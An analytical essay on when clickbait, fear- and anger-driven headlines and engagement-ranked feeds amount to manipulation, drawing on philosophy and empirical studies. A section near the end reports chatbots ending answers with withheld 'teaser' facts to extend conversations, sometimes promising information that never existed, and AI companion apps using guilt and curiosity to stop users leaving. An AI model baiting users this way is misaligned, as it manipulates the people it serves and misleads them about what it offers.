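# When content that exploits a momentary impulse is manipulation

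## The question, six cases and the basic terms

People who write headlines, post on social media or build chatbots often compete for responses that take about a second, such as a click, a reply or one more message. Some open a curiosity gap, which is the gap a person feels between what she knows and what the headline has made her want to know. Others stir fear or anger. Critics call much of this content manipulative, and its defenders answer that nobody forces anyone to click. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), philosophers wrote little about everyday manipulation until recently, and worries about online influence now motivate a good part of their work on it.

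A reader opens a social media app at lunch to see whether a friend has replied, and at the top of the feed she finds a headline: "The city will close one of its nine libraries in March. Here is which one." She had not thought about libraries all week. She taps, learns that it is the Eastfield branch, and is back in the feed within a minute.

One could say the headline served her, because she wanted to know something and found out within a minute. But one could also say that the editor created that want and then took a minute of her time to satisfy it. "Eastfield" would have fitted in the headline, but the editor left it out to get more taps. Both descriptions fit the same facts about that minute.

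*Bridging Systems* (2023), a paper on designing feeds and forums so that they divide people less, says that clicks, likes and shares are often an effective guide to what people want, but that rewarding them can also encourage misleading, sensational or outrageous content. A general verdict on feeds will therefore not settle the dispute, so this section looks at particular cases.

### Six cases

All six cases involve the same reader. In each, she sees an item at the top of her feed and responds at once, which takes her about a minute. Each item has a hook, the feature meant to trigger that immediate response. The hook works on a momentary impulse, a desire that arises from what is in front of her and would often fade with time or reflection.

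The library headline is the first case, the *kept promise*. The editor withholds one fact, and the article supplies it. In the *empty promise*, the headline reads "What this plumber found behind the wall left police speechless", but the article describes a box of old photographs and mentions no police officers. If clickbait means any headline or teaser that withholds or exaggerates information to get a click, both headlines are clickbait, so we can't tell from the label alone whether something manipulates anyone.

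Two cases involve fear. In the *true alarm*, a food agency issues a recall notice for one batch of peanut butter because of salmonella, and the reader has a jar from that batch. In the *inflated alarm*, she reads in a headline that a deadly parasite "could be in your tap water right now". The parasite exists, but it infects only a handful of people in the country each year, and her town has never had a case.

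The last two cases involve anger. The *fitting anger* case is an accurate report, with court records, that a city official stole from the fund for school meals. In the *baited anger* case, a stranger has posted a sneer at nurses, and the feed shows it to a nurse because it is likely to enrage her. She does not follow the stranger and learns nothing from the post, but she writes a furious reply.

Baited anger is the difficult case. The empty promise and the inflated alarm both mislead the nurse about something, but the stranger really was rude, and some anger at rudeness seems appropriate. The stranger may not have planned to provoke anyone, either. *The Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is rage bait* (Oxford University Press, 2025) defines rage bait as online content "deliberately designed to elicit anger or outrage", but the stranger may have written the post sincerely and forgotten it an hour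 later. If someone manipulated the nurse, it may have been whoever arranged for the post to reach her.

### How a ranking system scores an item

A recommender system arranged it. Recommender systems are software that ranks items and so determines which ones a person sees first. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual procedure, pieced together from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The software removes items that break the platform's rules and narrows the rest to a few hundred plausible candidates. It scores each candidate, sorts them by score, then adjusts the order slightly, for example to avoid ten posts in a row on the same subject.

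The number is mostly a weighted sum of predicted responses. A model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this particular reader will like the item, reply to it, share it and so on. The company attaches a weight to each kind of response. With p for a probability and w for its weight, the score is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

X, formerly Twitter, has published the weights it uses to rank posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The version that X published in August 2026 lowered the weight of a reply to 5 and still adds the weighted terms together.

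Some invented probabilities show how such a sum could rank two posts for the nurse. Suppose the model predicts a 1% chance that she replies to the library story, a 4% chance that she reposts it and a 10% chance that she likes it. Under the 2023 weights, the story scores 0.135 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.225. Suppose the chances for the sneer are 8%, 1% and 1%. It scores 1.08 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 1.095, nearly five times as much. With the reply weight at 5 and the other two unchanged, the sneer still scores about three times as much. (X's model also predicts negative feedback, which the example leaves out.) These three terms don't distinguish a delighted reply from a furious one.

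Replies are debatable evidence about the people who write them. Li and Gao class replies among the slow, thoughtful responses, since replying takes reading and composing. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry practitioners, also generally treats long comments as a sign of deliberation, but adds that people write them when ranting impulsively too. The nurse's reply is an impulsive rant.

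Li and Gao also distinguish estimating the probabilities, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which is a judgment by the platform about how much each response is worth. This bears on responsibility because somebody at the company decided how much a reply should count.

Single-step optimisation is the pure form of this procedure. The system picks each item only for the immediate response it is predicted to get. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023), a modelling paper on social networks, uses a rule of this type. At each time step, the rule shows each user the messages that the model rates most likely to be shared. Single-step optimisation does not account for whether the nurse regrets her reply by bedtime or deletes the app in a month.

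Thorburn and colleagues write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement" (clicks, likes, replies and similar actions). Some companies tune their ranking weights to keep people coming back over time, and many subtract points for items they would rather not spread. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues that gives the probability of a share a weight of 10 and the probability that the item is clickbait a weight of −10, so the two terms cancel for an item certain to be both shared and clickbait.

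Single-step optimisation is therefore an idealisation. It is useful for a dispute about one click because it prevents critics from basing a charge of manipulation on addiction or on tastes that shift over years of scrolling, and defenders from replying that the platform was aiming at the reader's long-run satisfaction.

### What the reader wants

People disagree about the library headline partly because "she got what she wanted" can mean several things.

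A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what a person chooses. When the reader taps the library story, the software infers that she likes local news. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) trace the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson's work of 1938 and note that people can choose only among the options in front of them. The inference is also uncertain. Brown gives six explanations that fit equally well when an imagined viewer stops at a video for twelve seconds, including that the viewer enjoys such videos, that the viewer hates them, and that a spouse has started talking.

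A stated preference is one a person reports when asked. For example, the same reader says in a survey that she wants fewer teasing headlines. Ashton and Franklin note that stated preferences also have drawbacks, because people may misreport what they want and the wording of a question can sway the answer.

Revealed and stated preferences do differ in practice. In a 2018 note that Moehring and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they disliked them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users who filled in a questionnaire about their basic values. The researchers compared posts from accounts these users followed with posts in the algorithmic feed, and found that the algorithm was more likely to boost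 posts that conflicted with a user's values. The questionnaire asked about values such as humility and hedonism, not about particular posts, so the study does not show that anyone regretted a particular click. But it does suggest that cases like the baited anger one may be common.

A considered preference is what a person would want after informed and unhurried reflection. If the reader had known how little the library article contained, and had thought about it for a moment, she might have preferred a headline that named the branch. Moehring and colleagues come close to this idea when they ask platforms to serve users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences". Considered preferences are hard to measure because they are hypothetical. Someone who fills in a survey while hurrying for a bus gives a stated preference, which may not be a considered one.

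All of these are preferences about items in a feed. People also have attitudes to their own wants, and the standard account of these attitudes comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as the reader's desire to open the article. Pomona College course notes quote this definition from the paper. A second-order desire is a desire about which of one's own desires to have or act on. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout on Frankfurt gives the example "I want to want to concentrate on my work".

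The philosophers Schuster and Lazar apply the idea to clickbait. A person may be unable to resist headlines about what a 1990s star looks like now, yet have a higher-order preference not to be drawn to them. Frankfurt's example is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves her. He contrasts her with the "wanton", who also wants both the drug and to abstain but does not care which desire moves her. Two readers who tap the same headline equally quickly can differ in this way.

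Akrasia is acting against one's own judgment of what is best to do. At midnight the reader judges that she ought to put the phone down and sleep, but she opens the article about the plumber anyway. The word is Greek for lack of self-control, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on weakness of will, and philosophers have often used "akrasia" and "weakness of will" interchangeably. Richard Holton does not. *What in the world is weakness of will?*, a paper on the debate he started, explains that he defines weakness of will as breaking a resolution. On his view, a smoker who admits that it would be best to stop, but has never resolved to, is akratic but not weak-willed.

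Most impulsive clicks are probably not akratic, though akrasia is easy to confuse with giving in to an impulse. At lunch the reader had not judged whether she should read the library story, so she had no judgment to act against. Akrasia also doesn't require a second-order desire. At midnight she may be content to be a curious person and think only that this is the wrong hour to indulge her curiosity.

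### Three questions

Arguments about clickbait often conflate three questions that have different kinds of answers: whether the hook caused the click, whether it was manipulative, and whether it was wrong.

The first is empirical. An editor can answer it for the library story by showing half the readers a headline with "Eastfield" in it and comparing the taps from each half. The other two are philosophical. The encyclopedia's article on manipulation calls one the identification question, which is how to tell which forms of influence are manipulative. Most answers describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, a kind of trickery, or a kind of pressure. The article calls the other the evaluation question, which is whether manipulation is always wrong, when it is wrong if not always, and why.

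Knowing that a hook has a large causal effect is not enough to answer the identification question. The recall notice may work better than any of the other five hooks, but hardly anyone would say that the food agency manipulated a woman who had contaminated peanut butter in her kitchen. A hook can also be manipulative even if it fails. In an early definition, the philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, so a headline that every reader scrolls past can still qualify.

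Answering the identification question also doesn't settle the evaluation question. The encyclopedia article describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Many people would call this manipulation and also call it justified. They could hold both views by saying that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect that other considerations may outweigh. They could also say that it is only presumptively wrong, meaning that in some settings the presumption lapses and the manipulation is not wrong at all. Playing on an audience's emotions in the theatre is a plausible example. The two accounts differ when a gentler method would have worked equally well, because the interrogator had a moral reason to use that method if the wrong is pro tanto, but no such reason if the presumption has lapsed.

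The two answers still constrain each other. If we define manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and hold that manipulation is always wrong all things considered, then only rational persuasion is ever permissible. A food agency that prints "SALMONELLA" in red capitals to frighten people into checking their cupboards would then be doing wrong. Few would accept that, so we have to revise either the definition or the moral claim.

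Most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as wrongful influence. Under that definition, we would have to decide whether the library headline was wrong before we could call it manipulative, so calling it manipulative could never be a reason for thinking it wrong. At the other extreme, Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book, discussed in the encyclopedia article, that manipulation is not even typically bad, since a good deal of everyday tact depends on it. If Cohen is right, a critic who proved that the editor manipulated the reader at lunch would still have to show that the editor did something wrong.

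## How curiosity gaps, fear and anger win clicks

Publishers run experiments every day to find out which headlines people click, and one has shared its archive with researchers. The results support much of what editors believe about curiosity, but give far less support to the common belief that fear and anger win clicks. The question is hard to settle partly because some researchers have counted clicks, while others have counted shares or comments.

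### From a question to an urge

Most accounts of the curiosity gap go back to the behavioural economist George Loewenstein. In *The psychology of curiosity* (1994), he described curiosity as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap in their knowledge.

At breakfast the reader did not know which library the city would close, and this did not bother her. At lunch the library headline made her wonder which one. It also raised the level of knowledge against which she measures her own, which *How Curiosity can be modeled for a Clickbait Detector* (2018), a paper that turns the theory into software, calls her reference point. That level now included the name of the branch, which she did not know. She felt the gap as a lack, and tapping the headline was the quickest way to end it.

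She had learned from the headline that a library would close, but she still felt that she was missing information. Andras Molnar, a behavioural scientist interviewed in Kish's *Why Clickbait Makes You Curious and Caloric Content Doesn't* (2021), said that clickbait "creates a feeling of deprivation out of thin air".

Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why satisfying it so often disappoints. If his theory is right, it disappoints because the strength of the urge depends on the gap the reader feels before she taps, not on the worth of the fact she finds afterwards. The library headline and the plumber headline could therefore create equally strong urges to tap, although only one of the articles supplies what its headline promised.

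One standard way to open a curiosity gap is the forward reference, a word such as "this" that points to something only the article identifies. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a paper on training people to spot clickbait, gives the example of a headline about why readers have never heard of "this" top travel destination. Another is to ask a question and answer it only in the article.

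Every headline leaves something out. When Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025) labelled 3,500 tweets from 18 Spanish-language news outlets for *Te Ahorré Un Click*, they in effect counted a tweet as clickbait if the missing fact was the news. In June 2020 an outlet reported that a golfer had tested positive for coronavirus at a PGA Tour tournament. They did not class this as clickbait, because the news was the tournament's first case, whoever the golfer was. They did class a November headline as clickbait for saying only that a Real Madrid player had tested positive before a match, because by then readers wanted to know which player would miss it. Three people labelled every tweet and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.825, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). So people can recognise a withheld fact fairly reliably, even if they disagree about whether withholding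 it is objectionable.

### What makes one gap pull harder than another

Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* that people care about some gaps in their knowledge and ignore others because of how much attention each one attracts. A question attracts attention if it is important (the person's wellbeing depends on the answer), salient (her surroundings keep it in view) or surprising (learning the answer changes her beliefs a great deal).

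Their model puts a price on uncertainty. In the simplest case, where the reader does not mind which answer is true and the article settles the matter, the model reduces to

curiosity = w × H

Here w is the attention she gives the question and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when she is sure and grows with the number of equally likely answers. With nine libraries equally likely to close, H is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. She was at least that uncertain at breakfast, but she wasn't curious because w was zero. The editor made her curious by raising w.

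The full model adds two terms to curiosity. One is the practical usefulness of the answer, for instance if she has books to return. The other is what Golman and colleagues call motivated attention, the wish to dwell on good news and look away from bad. This term can be negative, so a reader who loves the Eastfield branch and suspects the worst may scroll past the headline. Investors similarly tend to check their portfolios more often when markets are up than when they are down.

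To test the effect of importance, Golman and colleagues gave 838 people a series of picture puzzles, with a $2 bonus for solving the last three. The final puzzle was hard, and 475 people failed it. The researchers then offered to show them the solution if they clicked a button, and kept asking them to click again, up to ten times, without saying how many clicks it would take. The solution could no longer earn them the bonus, but 93% clicked at least once. In one group, the other two bonus puzzles had been easy, so the final puzzle alone had usually cost people the bonus. They clicked 5.7 times on average, compared with 4.3 in the other group, where most people had also failed an earlier bonus puzzle.

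In a second experiment, some people got the offer straight after failing the puzzle and others a day later, and five clicks were enough to reveal the solution. Of those who got the offer at once, 64% clicked through to the solution, against 38% of those who had waited. The desire faded overnight, but not entirely, since 87% of those who had waited still clicked at least once. The comparison included only 108 people, and a puzzle that someone has struggled with for a minute or two probably holds their interest longer than a headline they have glanced at.

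### When vague headlines lose

Most evidence from real readers comes from Upworthy, an American media site founded in 2012 that became famous for clickbait. Editors there commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story. The site then tested the most promising ones by showing each visitor one version, chosen at random, in a sidebar next to whatever they were reading. It recorded how many people saw each version and how many clicked. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the records of 32,487 such tests, run from January 2013 to April 2015, in *The Upworthy Research Archive*.

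Between June 2013 and January 2014, a caching problem probably caused the site to show everyone one version for a while and then switch to the next, so what visitors saw depended on when they visited rather than on chance. Matias (2024) reports that 22% of the archive's tests may be affected and advises against using them for causal research. The teams that had already published causal findings reran their analyses without those tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

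Earlier experiments did not settle whether headlines that withhold information win more clicks than informative ones. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) lists nine results from previous studies comparing curiosity headlines with plain summaries. Three favoured the summaries, two favoured the curiosity headlines and four showed no clear difference.

They suspected that the relation between a headline's detail and its clicks was hump-shaped. In laboratory studies, people are most curious about a trivia question when they are about half sure of the answer, and less curious when they have no idea or are nearly certain. Entropy alone would not predict the lower curiosity of people with no idea, since their uncertainty is at its maximum. In the model, weak attention has to account for it. If headlines work in the same way, adding detail to a very vague headline should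 gain clicks, and adding it to a detailed one should lose them.

To test this, they scored each headline for concreteness by averaging ratings of its words. "Tomato" is rated 5 and "idea" 1.62, and any named person, place or organisation counted as 5. The scores correlated at 0.61 with the judgments of 176 human raters. The analysis then covered 8,977 tests in which the picture stayed the same and only the headline varied.

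The results showed the hump, with extra detail helping in the vaguest tests and hurting in the most concrete ones. In the vaguest tests, the model predicts that a more concrete headline gets clicks from 0.91% of the people who see it and a less concrete one from 0.86%. In the most concrete tests, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the less concrete one. But extra detail helped significantly in only about 9% of tests and hurt in about 51%. At least for Upworthy's audience, leaving out detail usually increased clicks or made no difference. Readers who came to a site known for clickbait may have liked vagueness more than most people do.

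The scale is also only a rough measure of the curiosity gap. Adding "Eastfield" to the library headline would both raise its score and close the gap, as the theory requires. But "What this plumber found behind the wall left police speechless" is full of concrete nouns and still withholds what the reader wants to know. The study is therefore better evidence about vague wording than about withheld facts.

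A headline can fail because it is too vague to raise any particular question. Few people would tap "Something happened in the city today," which leaves out nearly everything. Russell Golman told Kish that people need to think about a specific thing that they do not know and could find out.

### Negative words, fear and anger

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the same archive to study emotion. They registered their predictions before getting access to the main data. After filtering, they had 12,448 tests containing 53,699 headlines, which people had seen about 205 million times and clicked about 2.8 million times. They counted emotional words using standard dictionaries and compared headlines for the same story, so the story's subject could not explain differences in clicks.

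For a headline of about 15 words, each additional negative word was associated with a 2.3% relative increase in click rate, and each additional positive word with a 1.0% relative decrease. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word corresponds to roughly three extra clicks for every 10,000 people who see the headline. That adds up on a site with millions of visitors, but negative wording is a small part of what makes a headline succeed. When one story about cannabis ran under four headlines, the best drew 62% more clicks than the worst.

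Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words of anger, fear and sadness would all win clicks. Only sadness did.

| Words in the headline | Predicted effect on clicks | Change in the odds of a click for a one-standard-deviation increase |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (all kinds) | more | +1.5% |
| Positive (all kinds) | fewer | −0.8% |
| Sadness | more | +0.7% |
| Fear | more | −0.7% |
| Anger | more | no significant change |
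| Joy | fewer | −0.9% |

A further test of whether anger's effect was small enough to treat as zero was inconclusive. An exploratory analysis also linked words for some blended emotions, including outrage, to more clicks. These results don't rule out an effect of anger on clicks, but the largest set of experiments on the question does not show that anger increases them, and it suggests that fear reduces them.

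The fear result is hard to explain. Motivated attention could explain it, since frightened readers may prefer not to know, but sad headlines should then put readers off too, and they attracted clicks. Another possible explanation is the method. The dictionary counts words, and "could be in your tap water right now" contains no obvious word for fear, although it is plainly meant to frighten. Robertson and colleagues say that their results show which words go with clicks, not what readers felt.

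Random assignment also can't fully isolate the effect of particular words here, because Upworthy randomised which headline a visitor saw but its editors chose the wording. A headline with "awful" in it may differ from its rivals in other ways, for example by being more specific about what went wrong. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a second large study of the archive, also finds that negative emotion words go with more clicks. It finds gains for more ordinary features too, such as longer headlines and pronouns like "I" and "she".

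### Clicks, shares and comments

A person can click on an article without anyone else knowing, but shares and comments are public. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this may be why their results for fear and anger differ from those of earlier research, much of which measured sharing. People who share an article are also telling others what they think and which side they are on.

Earlier work had identified moral language as an important driver of how far posts spread on social media, but in the Upworthy tests, headlines with more moral words got fewer clicks. Negative words also increased clicks less when moral words were present.

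Withholding a fact seems to do the reverse, winning clicks but losing shares. In *Did clickbait crack the code on virality?*, Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn (2022) counted the Twitter shares of 19,386 articles from 27 leading online publishers. Clickbait articles got far fewer shares on average, and the gap remained large after the researchers accounted for publishers choosing which articles to present as clickbait. They attribute the gap to readers noticing the attempt to manipulate them, thinking less of the source and declining to share the article. The share counts also fit a simpler explanation, that people share less because the articles disappoint them.

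Negative news does not seem to suffer in this way. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* studied links that people posted from news sites and found what its title states. The two results are compatible, since an article can be gloomy without hiding anything.

Anger probably suits comments better than clicks because an angry person wants to respond. The reader who wonders which library will close has to leave the feed to find out, but the nurse who sees the sneer already has everything she needs to be furious. There may be no article to open, and if there is one, reading it will not relieve her anger as a reply might. Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That's the Point* describes how Jieun Shin and colleagues sorted 568 Facebook headlines from 95 American news outlets. They classed headlines that use mockery, insults or cues for outrage as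 "rage bait" and those that withhold key details as "information bait". *Click me…!*, a study of clickbait on Facebook that counted reactions, shares and comments, notes that people sometimes respond to a post and its preview without reading the article.

X's 2023 ranking weights counted a reply for far more than a like, so a post that hardly anyone would click could still rank highly if it provoked replies.

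The evidence about anger is weaker than the evidence about clicks, however, because most studies of sharing and commenting are correlational. Researchers observe that angry posts spread, but they cannot easily rule out that the events behind those posts were bigger news. The Upworthy tests avoided this problem by holding the story constant. Some of the apparent difference between clicks and shares may therefore come from the research methods. A randomised test that recorded clicks, shares and comments on the same posts would make this much clearer.

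### Chatbots that end on a teaser

In March 2026, ChatGPT users began to complain that its answers ended like clickbait. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* collected examples from a Reddit discussion. An answer about the wolf cut, a layered haircut, ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" stylists make that can ruin it, without saying what it was. Another answer offered to reveal a "life changing hack". Some users said that when they asked for the promised information, ChatGPT never provided it, or it did not seem to exist.

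These endings have the same structure as the library and plumber headlines. The chatbot's answer raises a question the user had not asked and leaves out a fact that would have fitted in the same sentence, so the user has to send another message to get it. An ending resembles the kept promise if the mistake is real and the next answer explains it, and the empty promise if there was nothing to reveal.

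Some closing offers name what the user would get, whereas a teaser withholds the key fact. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* criticizes an answer on heart valve replacement that ended by offering to explain the survival rates, how risky the operation is today and which famous people have had it. The reporter called this clickbait too, but the offer listed its topics, and a person facing the operation might well want the survival rates.

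OpenAI responded within days. According to TechRound's *ChatGPT Has Been Flattering You And It Could Be Costing Your Business*, the company released an update in mid-March to reduce what its release notes called "teaser-style phrasing", and gave "You'll never believe…" as an example.

Users disagreed about where the teasers came from. Some suspected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for some responses and not others. If people tend to reply after a teaser, and the reward reflects that, a model could pick up the habit without anyone at the company intending it. Others suspected the system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation, which users normally do not see.

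*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a blog post from the same month, tested this by running models with no system prompt. Its author asked several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website, and got none in 450 runs. If the true rate had been 1%, the chance of seeing none would have been about 1%. In a wider test, the author put 864 varied questions to eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Again, none of the answers ended in a teaser, though the author had to overrule three mistakes by the grading model.

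The timing also fits a change to a shared instruction, which could take effect overnight. As far as the author could tell, the teasers had started in several models at once, and the raking question still produced one on 16 March but not on 17 March. The author could not run the same models with the actual ChatGPT instructions, which would have been the decisive comparison. The author also allows that training may have left the models prone to teasers once an instruction encouraged them.

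In the same test, GPT-5.4 mini plainly offered further help in 71% of its answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 6%, both without a system prompt. So OpenAI's smaller models did have a strong habit of prolonging the conversation that no hidden instruction can explain, but they did it by plainly offering more help.

None of these sources measured whether the teasers worked. MediaCat UK suggests a commercial motive, since OpenAI would find it easier to sell advertising if people used ChatGPT for longer. But MediaCat UK has no figures on whether people did, and OpenAI did not answer its questions.

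Better evidence on chatbots comes from companion apps, whose chatbots act as a friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined the replies to 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and judged about four in ten to be emotionally manipulative. Some of these replies appealed to guilt. Others appealed to curiosity, as when the companion mentioned that it had taken a selfie and asked whether the user wanted to see it.

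The researchers then tested such replies on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats, measuring how much people kept engaging after saying goodbye. The manipulative replies increased this by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, accounted for the increase. People were angry at the chatbot for trying to keep them and stayed to say so, much as the nurse stayed to answer the stranger. The same tactics made people more likely to see the app as manipulative and to say they would leave it.

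### What a click cannot distinguish

Plainly worded headlines attract readers too. *Reading dies in complexity* reports an experiment in which 524 people chose among headlines based on ones from *The Washington Post*. They were much more likely to select the simply worded versions (odds ratio 2.83). Hardly anyone would call simple wording a trick, since it helps people see what an article is about. But an editor who looked only at click rates would see the same kind of gain from a clear headline as from a teasing one.

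A curiosity gap can come from honest information. In the experiments in *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, people took a short test on each chapter of an article and then decided whether to read that chapter. Those who learned they had got a third of the answers right were more likely to read on than those who got no feedback. The feedback opened a gap by accurately showing them what they did not know, and it let them judge whether the chapter was worth their time.

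Negative words in a headline could win clicks in two ways. Robertson and colleagues cite research finding that people pay attention to negative things quickly and automatically, from infancy, which suggests that a word like "awful" catches the eye before the reader has judged anything. They also note that knowing about possible harm helps people plan for it and avoid it, which would give the reader a reason to open the article. Upworthy's records contain only totals for each headline, so we cannot tell from them whether a particular reader clicked for one of these reasons or both.

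Content can also mislead readers when every sentence in it is true. UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform* describes research by the economist Marta Serra-Garcia, who found that attention-grabbing summaries of scientific studies were no more likely than others to contain errors. But they tended to leave out more, especially about how the study was done, and this could give readers a false impression. To detect that, a researcher has to ask people what they believe after reading.

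A click rate doesn't measure whether readers' fear was proportionate to the danger, so an accurate warning and an exaggerated one could get the same click rate.

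## Whether such content bypasses reason

People who call clickbait manipulative often mean that it changes what a reader does without going through her rational deliberation. Philosophers call this bypassing reason. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) describes a version of this idea as the closest thing the literature has to a dominant view of manipulation. But "bypass" could mean that the person does not deliberate at all, that she deliberates without noticing the influence, or that something other than reasons sways her. Which of the six cases count as bypassing reason depends on which meaning we choose.

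### Influence without deliberation

An influence literally bypasses reason if it produces behaviour without any deliberation. The popular picture of subliminal advertising fits this description. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales of food and drink at a cinema by flashing "Drink Coca Cola" and "Hungry? Eat popcorn" for a thirtieth of a second at a time during a film. The study was a hoax, as the philosopher Eric Cave recounts in *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, but within a few years Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States had banned subliminal advertising. Later studies of subliminal messages gave mixed results.

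Each of the six hooks works only if the reader understands it. The library headline draws readers who understand that one of nine libraries will close and infer that the article names it. The sneer enrages the nurse only because she understands that it is about nurses. A negative word may catch a reader's attention automatically, as a smoke alarm does, but the reader still has to make sense of the headline before having any reason to tap it.

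Cave gives an exact definition that is almost as strict. One person bypasses another's rationality by changing her motives in a way that stops her from revising them in response to apparent reasons, which are beliefs that would count in favour of the revision if they were true. Cave does not count planting a false belief as a bypass, or getting someone to give a consideration more weight than it deserves. This rules out the plumber headline, which plants a false belief, and the parasite headline, which exaggerates a risk, though both are among the most likely of the six to be manipulative.

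In other work, Cave describes manipulation that appeals to unconscious motives. Gorin retells one of his examples, in which a man has grudgingly agreed to see a play. Halfway to the theatre he sets off his companion's compulsion to check the stove, and they turn back and miss the opening. A hook could work this way on some readers. If the parasite headline set off a compulsive fear of illness that a reader had never recognised in herself, she would be tapping from a motive she had no chance to consider. But the same headline would work differently on her neighbour, who is merely curious about parasites, so we can learn little from her case about such headlines in general.

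The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a definition of manipulation as literally bypassing reason is too narrow, since it excludes charm, exaggeration, guilt trips and most other things people ordinarily call manipulation. It would also exclude a con artist's plausible lies. So defenders of clickbait are right that it rarely bypasses reason literally, but this does little to show that it isn't manipulative.

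### What a reader who recognises clickbait may not see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. This would explain why people feel "played" when they find out, because they realise they did not understand their own motives at the time.

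They apply the definition to food. Nutrition labels do not manipulate diners, because they encourage people to slow down and think. Putting healthier dishes at eye level plausibly does, because it is meant to work outside the diner's awareness, though they accept that the benefit might justify it.

Like the cafeteria counter, a feed works partly by putting some things where people will see them first. A platform could reply that something has to come first. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

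An experienced reader, however, sees "Here is which one", knows that the editor left out the name to get a tap, and taps anyway. It is not obvious what anyone has hidden from her.

The reader can see the hook in the library headline, where the gap is in plain view, but she could miss it in the parasite headline. Gorin describes a doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment and truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do. The patient understands the figure but not how the wording influences her. Similarly, "could be in your tap water" and "infects a handful of people a year" are both true of the parasite, and a reader who sees only the first may not notice how much her reaction depends on which one she was shown. The plumber headline hides a simpler fact, that the article mentions no police. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of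 manipulation, so they can count this case too if the reader believes the headline.

Perhaps the selection process is hidden from the reader, but that alone does not make the influence covert. She does not know how many versions of the headline the editor tried, or what probability the ranking model assigned to her replying. X has published its weights, so she could look up the formula, but not the model's predictions about her. But the same software also ranked the food agency's recall notice, which would be covert too if not knowing how a feed ranks items were enough.

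Susser and colleagues can still exclude the recall notice, because they also require the manipulator to exploit a vulnerability. The notice relies on a fear of food poisoning, which should move someone with a contaminated jar in her kitchen. But then hiddenness no longer separates the recall notice from the parasite headline, and we would need to know when fear is a vulnerability rather than a sensible response.

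The hidden element is more plausibly the reason the feed showed her this particular item. The nurse can see that the stranger is rude, but nothing in the post would help her guess that it reached her because it was likely to enrage her. If the app had printed that reason above the post, she might have scrolled past. The covert reading therefore makes baited anger a much clearer case of manipulation than the kept promise, and I suspect most people would rank them the same way.

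The company's intention raises a difficulty, because it wanted replies and may never have thought about anger. The encyclopedia describes Gregory Whitfield's version of the covert view, on which manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and let them deny having them. This version fits the platform better, since the company could truthfully say that it ranked posts by predicted replies and never asked for rage. But if the company intended nothing beyond getting replies, it had no hidden intention to deny.

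### Nagging, guilt trips and open bait

Some manipulation seems to happen openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the nagging or its aim. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* takes its main example, a guilt trip, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she may know exactly what he is doing.

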